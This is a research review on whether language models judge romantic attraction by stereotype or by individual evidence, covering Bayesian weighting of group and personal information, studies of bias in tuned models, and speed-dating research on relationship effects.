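# Stereotypes and Individual Preference in Language Models' Judgments of Attraction and Romance

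## What would it mean for a model to judge attraction by stereotype?

*Can Large Language Models Detect Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?* (Matz, Peters and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ChatGPT could predict, from transcripts of 964 real four-minute speed dates between students, whether each pair would meet again. The model had only the words to go on, and it could use them in two ways. It could draw on how such conversations usually turn out, and predict that a second meeting was likely because the talk was cheerful and the two shared a hobby. Or it could draw on what these two people had told each other, for instance that one of them finds constant cheerfulness tiring.

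*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes the two steps in which language models are usually trained. The model first learns to predict upcoming words in a large collection of texts, typically from the internet. Its makers then train it to follow instructions, using texts that people or programs have written for that purpose. Almost everything in the first collection is about people other than the two students, so the model's information about them comes from the transcript.

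A stereotype is a general belief about what members of a group are like or want. It may be true on average, exaggerated or false. *Unasked Questions About Stereotype Accuracy* (Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt, 2018) uses a similarly neutral definition, but it takes a side in a long dispute within social psychology. It argues that social psychologists declared stereotypes inaccurate for decades without measuring them, while many of the textbooks it quotes stress error and bias. One can adopt the definition without taking a side. If stereotypes were false by definition, nobody could ask whether a given stereotype helps or harms a judgment. The definition should cover descriptions such as "Most men offer to pay on a first date", which a survey could check, but not rules of conduct such as "Men should pay on a first date", which no survey could show to be accurate or inaccurate.

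Suppose a dating service wants to predict how much Ruth, one of its users, would like to hear from a partner every day, on a scale from 0 to 10. A group-level prediction is based on what is typical of a group she belongs to. If people in that group average 7, the service predicts 7. An individual-level prediction is based on what she has said or done. If she told her last date that daily messages feel like homework, the service predicts something nearer 2. An idiosyncratic preference is one that would not be expected from either the person's group or the general popularity of what they like. The definition includes popularity because a preference can be unremarkable even when no stereotype explains it. Ruth's liking for a man at an event is not idiosyncratic if everyone else there liked him too, but it is if everyone else passed him over.

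### A false pattern and a missed person

"Judging by stereotype" can refer to two failures. A model may rely on a general pattern that is false or exaggerated, or it may ignore evidence about the individual. Matz and colleagues describe both in their introduction, warning that models may repeat stereotypical patterns from their training and overlook more idiosyncratic expressions of romantic preference. The two often appear together, but a model can commit either one alone. A model might greatly overstate how much women care about a partner's income, yet drop the assumption as soon as a woman writes that money does not interest her. Another might reproduce the survey averages exactly, but still apply them to a woman who has just told it the opposite.

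Stereotypes vary widely in accuracy. Jussim and colleagues report that for stereotypes about sex and ethnicity in the United States and Canada, the average belief in a sample of people correlates at 0.70 or higher with measured group characteristics, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking. An individual's beliefs are less accurate, with correlations averaging a little above 0.40. People usually get the direction of political differences right but overstate their size, often by half a standard deviation or more. Beliefs about national character bear almost no relation to how members of those nations describe their own personalities, although one study that compared the beliefs with behaviour found high accuracy. These findings concern human beliefs, mostly on subjects far from romance, so they can't establish whether any particular romantic pattern in a model's output is accurate. But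 they show that accuracy varies too much to assume in advance that such a pattern is true or false.

A model's failure to attend to the individual is easiest to see in a task unrelated to romance. Qiu and colleagues had language models act as booking assistants for simulated travellers, each with fixed tastes in price, duration, departure time and number of stops. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the traveller wanted. A program that used Bayes' rule, which determines how much new evidence should change a probability, picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, scored 37% after both the first and last rounds, where guessing would score 33%. People who tried the task improved from 39% to 47%. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a summary of the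 same work, says that instead of learning a traveller's preferences, models often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option. That is probably a reasonable first guess about real travellers, though not about these simulated ones, whose tastes the researchers had spread evenly. By the fourth round, it is a poor guess about a traveller who has paid extra for a direct flight three times in a row. Because this assumption is about people in general, it shows that a model can overlook an individual's preferences without using any belief about women, men or any other category.

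Newer models have surpassed those in that experiment, and both extended reasoning and training can reduce the weakness. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* compared people and a broad set of more recent models with optimal strategies, and its abstract reports that extended reasoning greatly improved how well models combined evidence. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of Gemma 2 9B on the flight task. The untrained version agreed with the ideal program's recommendation at close to the chance rate of one in three. A version trained on the travellers' true choices agreed 69% of the time, and a version trained on the ideal program's own guesses, including its early mistakes, agreed 84% of the time. The researchers also extracted estimates of the traveller's tastes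 from the models' internal activity. In the version trained on true choices, these estimates held more information than its recommendations used. A model may therefore misjudge what a person likes either because it never inferred her tastes or because it inferred them but didn't use them in its answer.

### How much weight the group deserves

Statistics has a standard rule for combining a group average with evidence about one member, and economists have long used it to study hiring. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, split the resulting estimate into a "group effect" and an "individual effect". Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, give the same formula in their survey of the field. In words:

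estimate = w × personal evidence + (1 − w) × group average

w = variance within the group / (variance within the group + error variance of the personal evidence)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from their average. The weight w runs from 0 to 1. It is large when members of the group differ a lot, because the average is then a poor guide to any one of them, and small when the personal evidence is unreliable. The rule assumes that wishes in the group and errors in the evidence both follow bell curves, and that the errors average zero.

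In Ruth's case, the group averages 7 on the wish for daily contact, with a standard deviation of 2. Her own remark points to 2, with an error standard deviation of 1, meaning that remarks from people with the same true wish scatter around it by about a point. The variance within the group is 4 and the error variance is 1, so the weight on her remark is w = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. The estimate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3.0. Under the same assumptions, the remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 0.9, so her true wish very probably lies between 1 and 5. If a model answers 6.0, its answer is well outside that range. The model behaves as if w were 0.2, since 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.0.

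We can calculate how much error each weight would produce if a judge applied it to every member of the group, assuming each member had made one remark as reliable as Ruth's.

| Weight on the person's own remark (w) | Estimate for Ruth | Typical error across the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (group average alone) | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 (the rule) | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 1 (own remark alone) | 2.0 | 1.0 |

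The last two rows show why using group information is not an error in itself. A judge who ignores the group average does slightly worse than one who gives it a weight of 0.2, because some remarks overstate or understate what the speaker wants and the average corrects a little for that. The gain is small here because the remark was fairly clear. If Ruth had only said something vague about liking her independence, with an error standard deviation of 4, the correct weight on her remark (w) would have been 0.2 and the right answer would have been 6.0. The typical error would then be 1.8 with the group average and 4.0 without it.

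At the other extreme, conclusive information about a person makes the group average irrelevant. Jussim and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that men average six feet in height and then learns that a particular man is five feet five. Statements about romantic wishes are seldom that conclusive, and people on first dates are polite, so a judge of attraction will mostly work between the two extremes. This reasoning concerns only accuracy, not whether it is fair to apply a group's average to a person. *The base rate principle and the fairness principle* contrasts the two standards for cases where no personal facts are known.

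### When a model uses too much of it

A model uses too much group information when its answers change less in response to personal evidence than the reliability of that evidence warrants. In the formula, its implied w is too low. Either of two mistaken assumptions would produce the answer of 6.0 for Ruth. The model may behave as if members of her group were nearly all alike, with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of the true 2, or as if her remark were far less reliable than it is, with an error standard deviation of 4 instead of the true 1. The first assumption is a false belief about the group, but it counts as ignoring the person because it makes the model give too little weight to evidence about the individual, even when the group average is correct.

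A wrong average does most harm to people about whom a model knows little, while a low w does most harm to people who have made themselves clear. Suppose the model takes the group's average to be 9 and weighs the evidence correctly. Its estimate for Ruth is 3.4, which is only 0.4 too high, because it depends mostly on her own words. For a member of the group who has said nothing, the estimate is 9, which is the full 2 points too high. The difference between the two kinds of harm grows as someone says more. After five independent remarks like Ruth's, all pointing to 2, w should rise to about 0.95 and the estimate should fall to 2.2. *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (2025) makes the same distinction in a general model of pay, separating an employer's possibly mistaken perception of a group from the informativeness of a worker's signal. Aigner and Cain assumed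 that employers estimate group averages without bias, reasoning that competition weeds out those who do not, but nothing in the formula guarantees that a language model will do the same.

The weight can also differ between groups. Fang and Moro describe a case, which goes back to the economist Edmund Phelps, where two groups have the same average and the same spread but the employer reads one group's signals less precisely. In dating, a model might understand one group's way of talking better than another's. Suppose Ruth and a man from the group it understands less well make equally clear remarks that point to 2. If the model reads his with an error standard deviation of 2, then w is 0.5 for him and his estimate is 4.5, against 3.0 for her. The model needs no false belief about his group's wishes to reach this result. His estimate is closer to the average only because the model understands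 his remarks less well, and a better reader would have no reason to move it that far.

Models can weigh group and personal evidence almost correctly when someone lays the problem out for them. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both since replaced, that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, learned that one of the two had recently performed surgery, and estimated again. Their answers were close to what Bayes' rule required. The test was easy, though, because in at least 99% of trials the models put the chance that a nurse performs surgery at exactly zero, so the personal evidence settled the answer regardless of group. The order of the questions still mattered. When Claude had first stated how often doctors and nurses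 perform surgery, its second estimate was 100% in all 210 sessions. When that question came last, its median estimate was 95%.

Results for ordinary opinions are more mixed. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) asked nine small open models to predict whether users of a debate website would agree with a proposition. On a scale where guessing scores about 50, the models averaged 50.5 with no information about the user, 56.0 with demographic details, 56.5 with the user's own earlier statements and 57.8 with both. Demographic details accounted for most of the improvement in politics and religion. Earlier statements helped more in travel, cars, sports and entertainment, where tastes follow group lines less closely. In some categories, the models did worse with both kinds of information than with the earlier statements alone. A judge who followed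 the weighting rule would not, on average, lose accuracy by learning more, so this drop could mean that the models gave the group too much weight. The evidence is weak because the differences were mostly small and small models may also handle long prompts badly.

Even with the correct weight, the rule misjudges people who are unusual for their group. Aigner and Cain derive the average estimate it gives for someone whose true value is known. For a person in Ruth's group whose true wish is 2, the average estimate is 3.0, one point too high, because the rule pulls estimates towards 7. For a person whose true wish is 7, the average estimate is correct. If w is 0.2, the average estimate for the first person rises to 6.0, while the second person's is still correct. A model that relies too heavily on the group can therefore seem accurate to most of its users and be badly wrong about those with unusual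 preferences.

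## How could a model learn stereotypes of romance from text?

People do not write about events in proportion to how often they happen, which researchers call reporting bias. The texts used in a language model's first stage of training may therefore not show it what couples are usually like. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) traces reporting bias to a rule of conversation named by the philosopher Paul Grice, which leads people to leave obvious facts unstated. News writers also seek out the unusual. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives the example that news text mentions plane crashes far more often than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common.

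When people write about some experiences more than others, an experience that only a minority have can appear in the majority of accounts. Suppose that one couple in ten has a serious quarrel about money in a given year, and that people are ten times as likely to write about such a year as about a quiet one. There will then be ten accounts of a quarrelling couple for every nine of a quiet one, so 53% of the couples in the texts will have quarrelled, though only 10% of all couples did.

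Fiction and advice columns give a skewed picture of couples. A novelist needs an obstacle between the lovers, and people who write to an advice column usually have a problem, which the columnist hears about from only one partner. Stories also reuse stock scenes. Many films and novels show a man kneeling with a ring, while a couple who decided to marry during an ordinary conversation may have left no record. Stock scenes make conventional behavior look more common than it is, while the habit of leaving out the obvious makes it look less common, so it is hard to predict from first principles which beliefs about couples a model would get wrong.

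Models can amplify these distortions or partly correct them. Earlier studies had repeatedly found that smaller models amplify reporting bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colours of objects and found that very large ones, such as PaLM and GPT-3, overcame some of it. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) likewise concludes that models overcome the bias only to some extent. These studies measured colours and everyday events, so applying their findings to romance is an inference.

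### From word patterns to answers

A model can learn a stereotype from text that never states it. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) illustrates this with the word "cause". Its meaning is neutral, but it often appears near words such as "damage" and "illness", and people come to associate it with bad things. Programs that represent each word by the words that appear near it pick up associations between social groups and traits in the same way, and these resemble the associations that psychologists measure in people. If "bride" appears near "wedding" more often than "groom" does, a model can associate weddings more strongly with women than with men without reading that women care more about weddings.

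A model can exaggerate a pattern further when it turns learned probabilities into a single answer. Suppose that the woman is the one who wants to talk about the relationship in 60% of the relevant passages, and the man in 40%. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly might pick its answers at random in the same proportions, and would then name the man 40 times in 100. If it always gives the most likely answer, it will never name him. When the model has no other information about the couples, always naming the woman is more accurate, because it is correct 60% of the time and random picking is correct 52% of the time. But it is wrong about every couple in which the man wants to talk. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research, not about couples, in which models favoured simpler or more common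 patterns even when working from examples in the prompt.

### Traits that set a group apart

A stereotype can also form around a trait that is rare in the group. Psychologists call a trait representative of a group when it is much more common there than elsewhere, which a ratio can express:

representativeness = P(trait | group) / P(trait | others)

Here P(trait | group) is the share of the group's members who have the trait. If 10% of men and 5% of women do something, the ratio for men is 2, yet 90% of men do not do it. The mistake is easy to make because the trait is evidence about sex. If there are equal numbers of men and women, two thirds of the people who do it are men. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of red hair among people of Irish descent. About 10% have it, compared with less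 than 2% of the world's population, so the ratio is above 5 even though about 90% do not have red hair.

Jeoung and colleagues looked for this kind of exaggeration in models' beliefs about American political parties. In a long-running election survey, Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves on ten issues, mostly on scales from 1 to 7. Six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, then estimated where each party stood. The researchers described the exaggeration with a number, γ (gamma):

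predicted Republican average = true Republican average + γ × (true Republican average − true Democratic average)

A γ of 0 means no exaggeration. Survey respondents who made the same estimates had an average γ of 0.44, while the models ranged from 0.59 to 1.66, with GPT-4 at 0.89. If Republicans really averaged 4.5 on some issue and Democrats 3.5, these values would give estimates for Republicans of 4.9 from people, 5.4 from GPT-4 and 6.2 from Gemini. The models got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size. Part of the overstatement may come from the wording, because the question was about the party, and a party can take firmer positions than its voters. But the survey respondents answered the same question, so the wording does not explain why the models exaggerated more.

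The evidence that representativeness causes the exaggeration is weaker. When Jeoung and colleagues estimated how far the most distinctive answers pulled each model's predictions, most averages were positive, but the estimates varied so much between issues that the standard deviation usually exceeded the average. For Republicans, GPT-4's average was slightly below zero. On a separate questionnaire about moral values, γ was smaller for every model except Qwen 2.5, and negative for one. A similar test for romance would compare surveys of what men and women want from a partner with models' estimates of the same averages. Without such a test, representativeness is only a plausible source of romantic stereotypes in models.

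### What later tuning changes

Tuning a model to give answers people approve of can stop it from voicing a stereotype without removing the association. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined eight tuned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. An earlier version, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), reports that GPT-4 passed the standard direct tests. When a question about two people could not be answered from the information given, GPT-4 recognised this 98% of the time.

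The researchers then gave the models an indirect task, adapted from a test that measures how quickly people pair words with groups. Each prompt contained two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words. The model had to write one of the names after each word. One list, quoted in the blog post *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024), includes "children", "marriage", "wedding" and "management". A score of 1 means the model matched every word to the name that fits the stereotype, 0 means no overall tendency, and −1 means a complete reversal.

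On the lists that contrast family with career, Claude 3 Opus scored 0.95, GPT-4 0.76 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.12, according to the supplement by Bai and colleagues. A model that placed 88% of each kind of word with the expected name would score 0.76. Some models' scores depended heavily on the prompt's wording. The largest Llama 2 model scored 0.04 with the main prompt and 0.65 with another, while GPT-4 stayed between 0.76 and 0.92. Across all eight models, 15 of the 21 stereotypes tested showed a consistent bias in the supplement's main analysis, compared with 19 in the earlier version. The average score for sexual orientation was −0.12, the opposite of the stereotype, because several models paired gay people with positive words.

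In a second task, which tested decisions, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple who were to lead two workshops, one on weddings and one on management, and then suggested who should lead which. It tended to give Julia the wedding workshop and Ben the management workshop, and all the other models except the smallest Llama 2 showed a similar tendency. Bias was weaker when GPT-4 judged one person at a time. Bai and colleagues found that it approved of female students studying science 91% of the time when it only had to answer yes or no.

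Of the evidence on how models acquire stereotypes, this comes closest to romance. It shows that tuned models link women with weddings and family, and that the link affects their choices about a couple. It does not identify the texts that produced the link. The tasks also included nothing about what either partner wanted, so they do not show whether a model would still send Ben to the management workshop if he had said he loves planning weddings.

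More recent models show the same split between direct and indirect answers, but some lose much of the bias when they reason before answering. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found little stereotyping in direct answers from ChatGPT, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, but a lot in indirect ones. Apsel and Jones repeated the word task for 15 stereotypes, with and without reasoning. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's fell from 0.41 to 0.13, but that compared two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed. The link between gender and career was among those that weakened most. Reasoning did not have this effect on neutral words like "cause", so it does not weaken associations in general. It may instead help models apply rules learned in tuning when a stereotype is easy to recognise. If so, a familiar belief about women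 and weddings would be easier to correct than a romantic assumption that nobody thinks of as a stereotype.

Researchers have to compare tuned and untuned models to isolate the effect of tuning. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models continue sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the untuned models produced text that favoured the speaker's group and disparaged others, but only some of the tuned ones did, which suggests that tuning often reduces this bias.

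Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, found effects in other directions. They tested ten models on invented job candidates, before and after tuning. Before tuning, the models chose women about 3% more often than otherwise identical men, and afterwards about 13% more often. The advantage of Black over white candidates grew from about 2% to 10%, and the penalty for disabled candidates from about 3% to 8%. Real employers give Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses, so the tuned models' racial bias was the opposite of the human one. These effects grew partly because tuning made the models respond more to candidates' characteristics in general. The untuned models had barely responded to qualifications, and tuning more than tripled the weights on those, though the effects of gender and race grew even faster.

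The texts used for tuning also have gaps. In the safety part of one model family's tuning data, Wang and colleagues found that material advocating equality for disabled people was 34% less common than material advocating gender equality. They suggest that this helps explain why tuning favoured female candidates but not disabled ones. A similar imbalance could contribute to some models' tendency to side with women in couples' disputes, but evidence from hiring decisions cannot establish that.

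Efforts to prevent stereotyping can lead a model to overlook the individual. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), researchers had models decide how much to trust reports in a game where the right degree of trust could be calculated. The researchers varied the description of the person reporting, and the models disregarded useful information when a description of someone's identity activated their fairness rules. The game did not involve dating, but a dating assistant with this weakness might discount what a user says about herself because her profile mentions her ethnicity. It would then overlook her as an individual even if it held no false belief about her group.

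### Stereotypes formed from feedback

A model cannot learn a stereotype about a group that does not exist from its training text. Wu and colleagues, from Princeton and the University of Chicago, invented four such groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, for a hiring game that psychologists had earlier run with people. In each of 40 rounds, the model was given a job and one applicant from each group, chose an applicant, and was told whether the hire had succeeded. The four kinds of job were represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. The model was not told that every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job.

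The researchers measured how strongly the models sorted groups into different jobs, on an index from 0 (each group spread evenly across jobs) to 2 (each group in only one kind of job). Random hiring scored 0.25, people scored 0.84, and the newest models averaged 1.39, with OpenAI's o3 at 1.83. Newer and larger models sorted more than their predecessors, even though they did better on standard tests of bias. Because success was so likely, the first Tufa doctor usually did well. The model then hired another Tufa as the next doctor and never got evidence that a Weki would have done equally well. Since all applicants were equally able, the model lost no points by doing this, and only the groups it had stopped considering were disadvantaged.

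The models assigned the groups to different jobs from one run to the next, varying about as much as human players did, so the invented names did not carry a fixed stereotype. Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception, because its assignments were more stable across runs when it answered without written reasoning. The names or their order may have contributed to this. Training on text may have made the models ready to generalise from a few successes, but it did not give them the content of these stereotypes.

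A matchmaking assistant that remembers which introductions worked could go wrong in the same way. After a few good matches between engineers, for example, it might stop introducing engineers to artists. This is an inference, since Wu and colleagues tested hiring, refugee resettlement and military postings. The problem may be milder in dating, because many introductions fail. When the success rate in the hiring game was only 10%, GPT-4o's choices were close to random, presumably because failures gave it a reason to try someone else.

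The most effective remedy in the hiring game was a bonus that shrank each time the model hired from the same group for the same kind of job. With this bonus, almost all the models sorted less than random hiring would. Telling them to be fair helped much less. In the refugee version, personal details also reduced sorting by ethnicity. Telling the model each person's age and education reduced it by 0.70 on the index, and telling it their hair colour and tattoo shape reduced it by 0.42. The researchers had assigned all these details at random. A model that stops sorting people by ethnicity because it has been told their education may therefore have begun to sort them by education instead.

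## How much of attraction is particular to the two people?

A language model that overlooks what is particular to two people makes an avoidable mistake only if their attraction depends on something particular to them and the model's information could have revealed it. If everyone at a dating event agreed about who was attractive, a model could predict each person's liking from the other's popularity without considering individual taste. If individual taste mattered a great deal but showed only after two people met, a model that had seen only their profiles would miss it, but so would a matchmaker or an old friend. Psychologists have tried to measure both how much of attraction is particular to the pair and how much of that part anyone can predict.

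### Separating the pair from the two people

Speed dating gives psychologists unusually good data on this question. At a typical event, single people talk for about four minutes with each of a dozen others and answer a few questions after every conversation. They also say whom they would like to see again, and the organisers put two people in touch if both say yes. Each participant therefore rates many people and is rated by many. Married couples cannot supply such data. If a wife is satisfied with her husband, psychologists cannot tell from her rating alone whether she is easily pleased, he would make anyone happy, or the two suit each other.

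The social relations model, a statistical method developed by the psychologist David Kenny and others, separates these possibilities. When person i rates person j:

liking of i for j = overall mean + actor effect of i + partner effect of j + relationship effect of i and j

The actor effect is i's average rating of everyone minus the overall mean, so it is negative for a choosy person. The partner effect is the average rating j receives minus the overall mean, so it measures j's popularity. The relationship effect is how much more or less i likes j than we would expect from i's choosiness and j's popularity.

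Suppose that Ann and Dee each meet Bo and Cy and rate them out of 10.

| | Bo | Cy | Average given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Dee | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average received | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The overall mean is 6. Both women give an average of 6, so both actor effects are 0. Bo's partner effect is +1 and Cy's is −1. From these figures alone, one would expect each woman to give Bo a 7 and Cy a 5. Ann gave Bo an 8 and Cy a 4, so her relationship effects are +1 with Bo and −1 with Cy. Dee gave both men a 6, so hers are −1 with Bo and +1 with Cy. Although Dee rated the men equally, she liked Cy more than his popularity would suggest. The squared distances of the four ratings from the mean add up to 8. Partner effects account for 4 of this and relationship effects for the other 4, so in this example half of the variation comes from the men's popularity and half from the particular pairs.

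Four ratings cannot show whether Ann has a special liking for Bo or was in a generous mood when she wrote the 8. Studies therefore need at least two measures of each person's liking for each other person. Eastwick and Hunt (2014), in *Relational Mate Value*, randomly divided the items on each of their questionnaires into two halves. If Ann rates Bo unusually highly, the difference counts as a relationship effect if it appears in both halves and as error if it appears in only one. People fill in both halves at one sitting, though, so a mood that lasts through the questionnaire will look like a real liking.

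A relationship effect can reflect a general pattern rather than an idiosyncratic preference. If engineers generally prefer other engineers, an engineer's extra liking for another engineer is a relationship effect, but someone who knew their professions could have predicted it. The size of the relationship effects is therefore an upper limit on how much of the liking is idiosyncratic.

### What a questionnaire can predict before a date

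Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017), in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, used this method on two groups of American students, 163 who attended speed-dating events in 2005 and 187 in 2007. After each date, the students rated how much they liked the other person, how sexually attracted they were and how likely they were to say yes. The particular pairing of two people was the largest single source of variation in these ratings. Excluding error, these relationship effects made up between 45% and 50% of the variation, depending on the sample and on whether men or women were rating.

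One or two weeks before the event, the students completed a half-hour questionnaire with more than 100 measures, including personality, values, self-rated attractiveness and what they wanted in a partner. The researchers tried to predict each part of attraction from these answers with random forests, a technique that averages the predictions of thousands of decision trees, each built from a random portion of the data. A random forest can find combinations that nobody thought to look for. It could detect, for instance, if outgoing dates appealed mainly to people with low self-esteem.

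| Part of attraction | Share of all variation in ratings | How much of that part the questionnaires predicted | Correlation when trained on 2005 and tested on 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor effects | 12–14% | 4–18% | 0.19 |
| Partner effects | 23–26% | 7–27% | 0.26 |
| Relationship effects | 31–36% | −5% to 1% | −0.06 for men, 0.02 for women |

A negative percentage means the predictions were worse than assuming the same relationship effect for every pair. The questionnaires did help predict individual tendencies. People who considered themselves attractive were more popular, and how selective people expected to be helped predict how much they liked their dates. But no combination of a man's and a woman's answers predicted whether those two would especially like each other.

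Joel and colleagues tested in two ways whether a weak method had caused this failure. They created artificial data in which pairs liked each other because of combinations of traits and preferences, and the random forests found those combinations. They also gave the random forests the students' impressions from just after each date, which predicted 16–29% of the relationship effects. The best predictor was the feeling of chemistry. The second test shows that the ratings contained something predictable, but feeling chemistry is close to feeling desire, so the test does not show that an onlooker could have seen the attraction.

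The finding still leaves room for a better predictor. Attraction might depend on many combinations of traits, each with an effect so small that detecting it would take thousands of participants. The students were also similar in age and circumstances. In a more varied group, some relationship effects would be easy to predict, since most twenty-year-olds would rather date each other than people of forty. But that would be a prediction about groups, and it would not show what is particular to Ann and Bo. The questionnaires also did not record how people look, speak or write, which a judge with photographs or transcripts could use.

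### From first impressions to later contact

A judge loses little by missing a special liking formed in four minutes if that liking is gone by the next morning. To test whether it lasts, *Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating* (Baxter, Maxwell and colleagues, 2022) combined three speed-dating studies with 559 participants and more than 6,600 dates. Two of the studies used the same student events as Joel and colleagues, plus one event for men who date men. The third took place at a comic-book convention in Toronto. The researchers sent surveys for one to four months to participants who had matched (both people had said yes).

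Both popularity and special liking predicted what people did next, with average correlations of 0.22 and 0.15 across all the later outcomes. Baxter and colleagues also report odds ratios, where 1 means no association and larger numbers mean that the outcome becomes more likely as popularity or liking increases. The other person's popularity was the better predictor of sending the first message, with a ratio of 1.92 compared with 1.56 for special liking. Special liking was the better predictor of meeting up or keeping in touch, at 1.43 compared with 1.15 for popularity. Contact was also more likely when the other person had especially liked the participant (1.47).

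These correlations are small, and people's impressions presumably changed after the event. But the participants had already chosen each other, which excludes many of the pairs with little interest and probably makes the correlations weaker than they would be among all pairs. Relationship effects are therefore more than noise. Once they exist, they help to predict who will pursue whom, although nobody has managed to predict the effects themselves from questionnaires.

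### Do people like partners who match their ideals?

The most obvious way to predict a special liking is to ask people what they want and find someone who fits. In *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024) tested this with 10,358 people, some single and some with partners, in 43 countries and 22 languages. They measured how much participants wanted each of 35 traits in a partner, and checked whether participants felt more positively about a particular person when that person's traits matched their preferences more closely. The researchers committed to their analyses in advance because earlier studies had used different methods and reached conflicting answers.

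Much of the conflict came from one statistical problem. Nearly everyone wants a kind partner, and people who are happy with a partner tend to describe that partner as kind. A simple comparison will therefore find that happy people have partners who match their ideals, even if nobody's particular ideals made any difference. Researchers can correct for this by first subtracting the average rating of each trait. Suppose people on average rate the desirability of kindness at 9 and of ambition at 6, while Ann rates them at 9 and 3. After the subtraction, her preference for kindness is exactly average, and her preference for ambition is 3 points below average.

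With this correction, a match that was one standard deviation closer went with feelings that were 0.19 standard deviations more positive, and the match explained about 4% of the variation in feelings. When the researchers also accounted for how well the person fitted the ideals that people generally share, the 0.19 fell to 0.11. They then looked at traits one at a time, for example testing whether humour mattered more to people who said they wanted a funny partner. It did, but the average effect across traits was only 0.04. Results were similar for people who had stated their ideals before their relationship began, so the small match probably doesn't arise only because people adjust their ideals to fit their partner.

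People were also wrong about what they respond to in general. Both sexes, especially women, understated how much attractiveness affected their feelings about partners. Women overstated the importance of earning potential, and men understated it. A language model trained on what people write about their ideal partners could therefore learn a false pattern about attraction even if every writer was sincere.

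Given these results, the weight a judge should give to a person's own words depends on the task. Ruth, in the earlier example, said that daily messages felt like homework. The right weight on her remark was 0.8, because the task was to estimate what she wanted and she had described it fairly clearly. A statement that she likes ambitious men is much weaker evidence of which of two men she will be drawn to, so a model that mostly disregards it may be right to do so.

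Other attempts to explain who likes whom have had little more success. Eastwick, Joel and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting romantic interest during early relationship development*, followed 208 single people for seven months as they reported on 1,065 potential partners. They found no sign that people were more interested in those who matched their ideals, and only modest support for the broader idea that certain types of people are drawn to certain other types. Eastwick and Joel's (2025) review, *How Do People Feel About Mates?*, reports that repeated observations of each person often do show differences in what makes people happy with a partner. But attempts to explain those differences by personality or other lasting traits usually find small effects, which often fail to replicate. So a judge who wants to know whether Ruth enjoys being teased would probably learn more from how she has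 reacted to teasing than from her personality profile.

### Shared standards and private taste

Psychologists disagree about whether attraction depends mainly on shared standards or on the fit between two people. One view, common in evolutionary psychology, is that people differ in "mate value", meaning that some have more of the traits nearly everyone wants, such as good looks and status, and that people end up with the most desirable partner they can attract. Evidence from first meetings gives this view considerable support. In *Mate Evaluation Theory*, Eastwick, Finkel and Joel estimate that partner effects, the differences in how attractive people are to others in general, typically make up 20–30% of the variation in attraction between strangers. Individual characteristics, such as height or narcissism, commonly correlate with strangers' attraction at between 0.20 and 0.40, and the correlation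 for physical attractiveness can be higher.

The evidence for private taste comes from the relationship effects, which are usually at least as large as the partner effects, and from how ratings change as people get to know each other. Eastwick and Hunt had 129 students rate classmates of the other sex in the second and fourteenth weeks of a term. The students met weekly in groups of 16 or 17 and had to take part in discussions. In the second week, agreement about who was attractive accounted for 22% of the variation in attractiveness ratings, and 20% was particular to the pair. By the fourteenth week, agreement had fallen to 18% and the particular part had risen to 28%. Averaged over attractiveness, status and popularity, agreement fell from 18% to 13%. The fall in agreement was statistically reliable, but the rise in the particular part was not. Only 28 of the students were men, and each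 student rated fewer than five classmates on average.

Mate evaluation theory tries to account for both sets of findings. In its main example, Tomás tells a funny story and Patty likes him more for it. Her reaction may have four sources. People in her culture generally find funny people likeable, which contributes to Tomás's partner effect. Patty may be a cheerful person who takes most things well, which contributes to her actor effect. She may also have a particular taste for funny men, and the story may contain a joke about a class they took together. Both of these contribute to the relationship effect.

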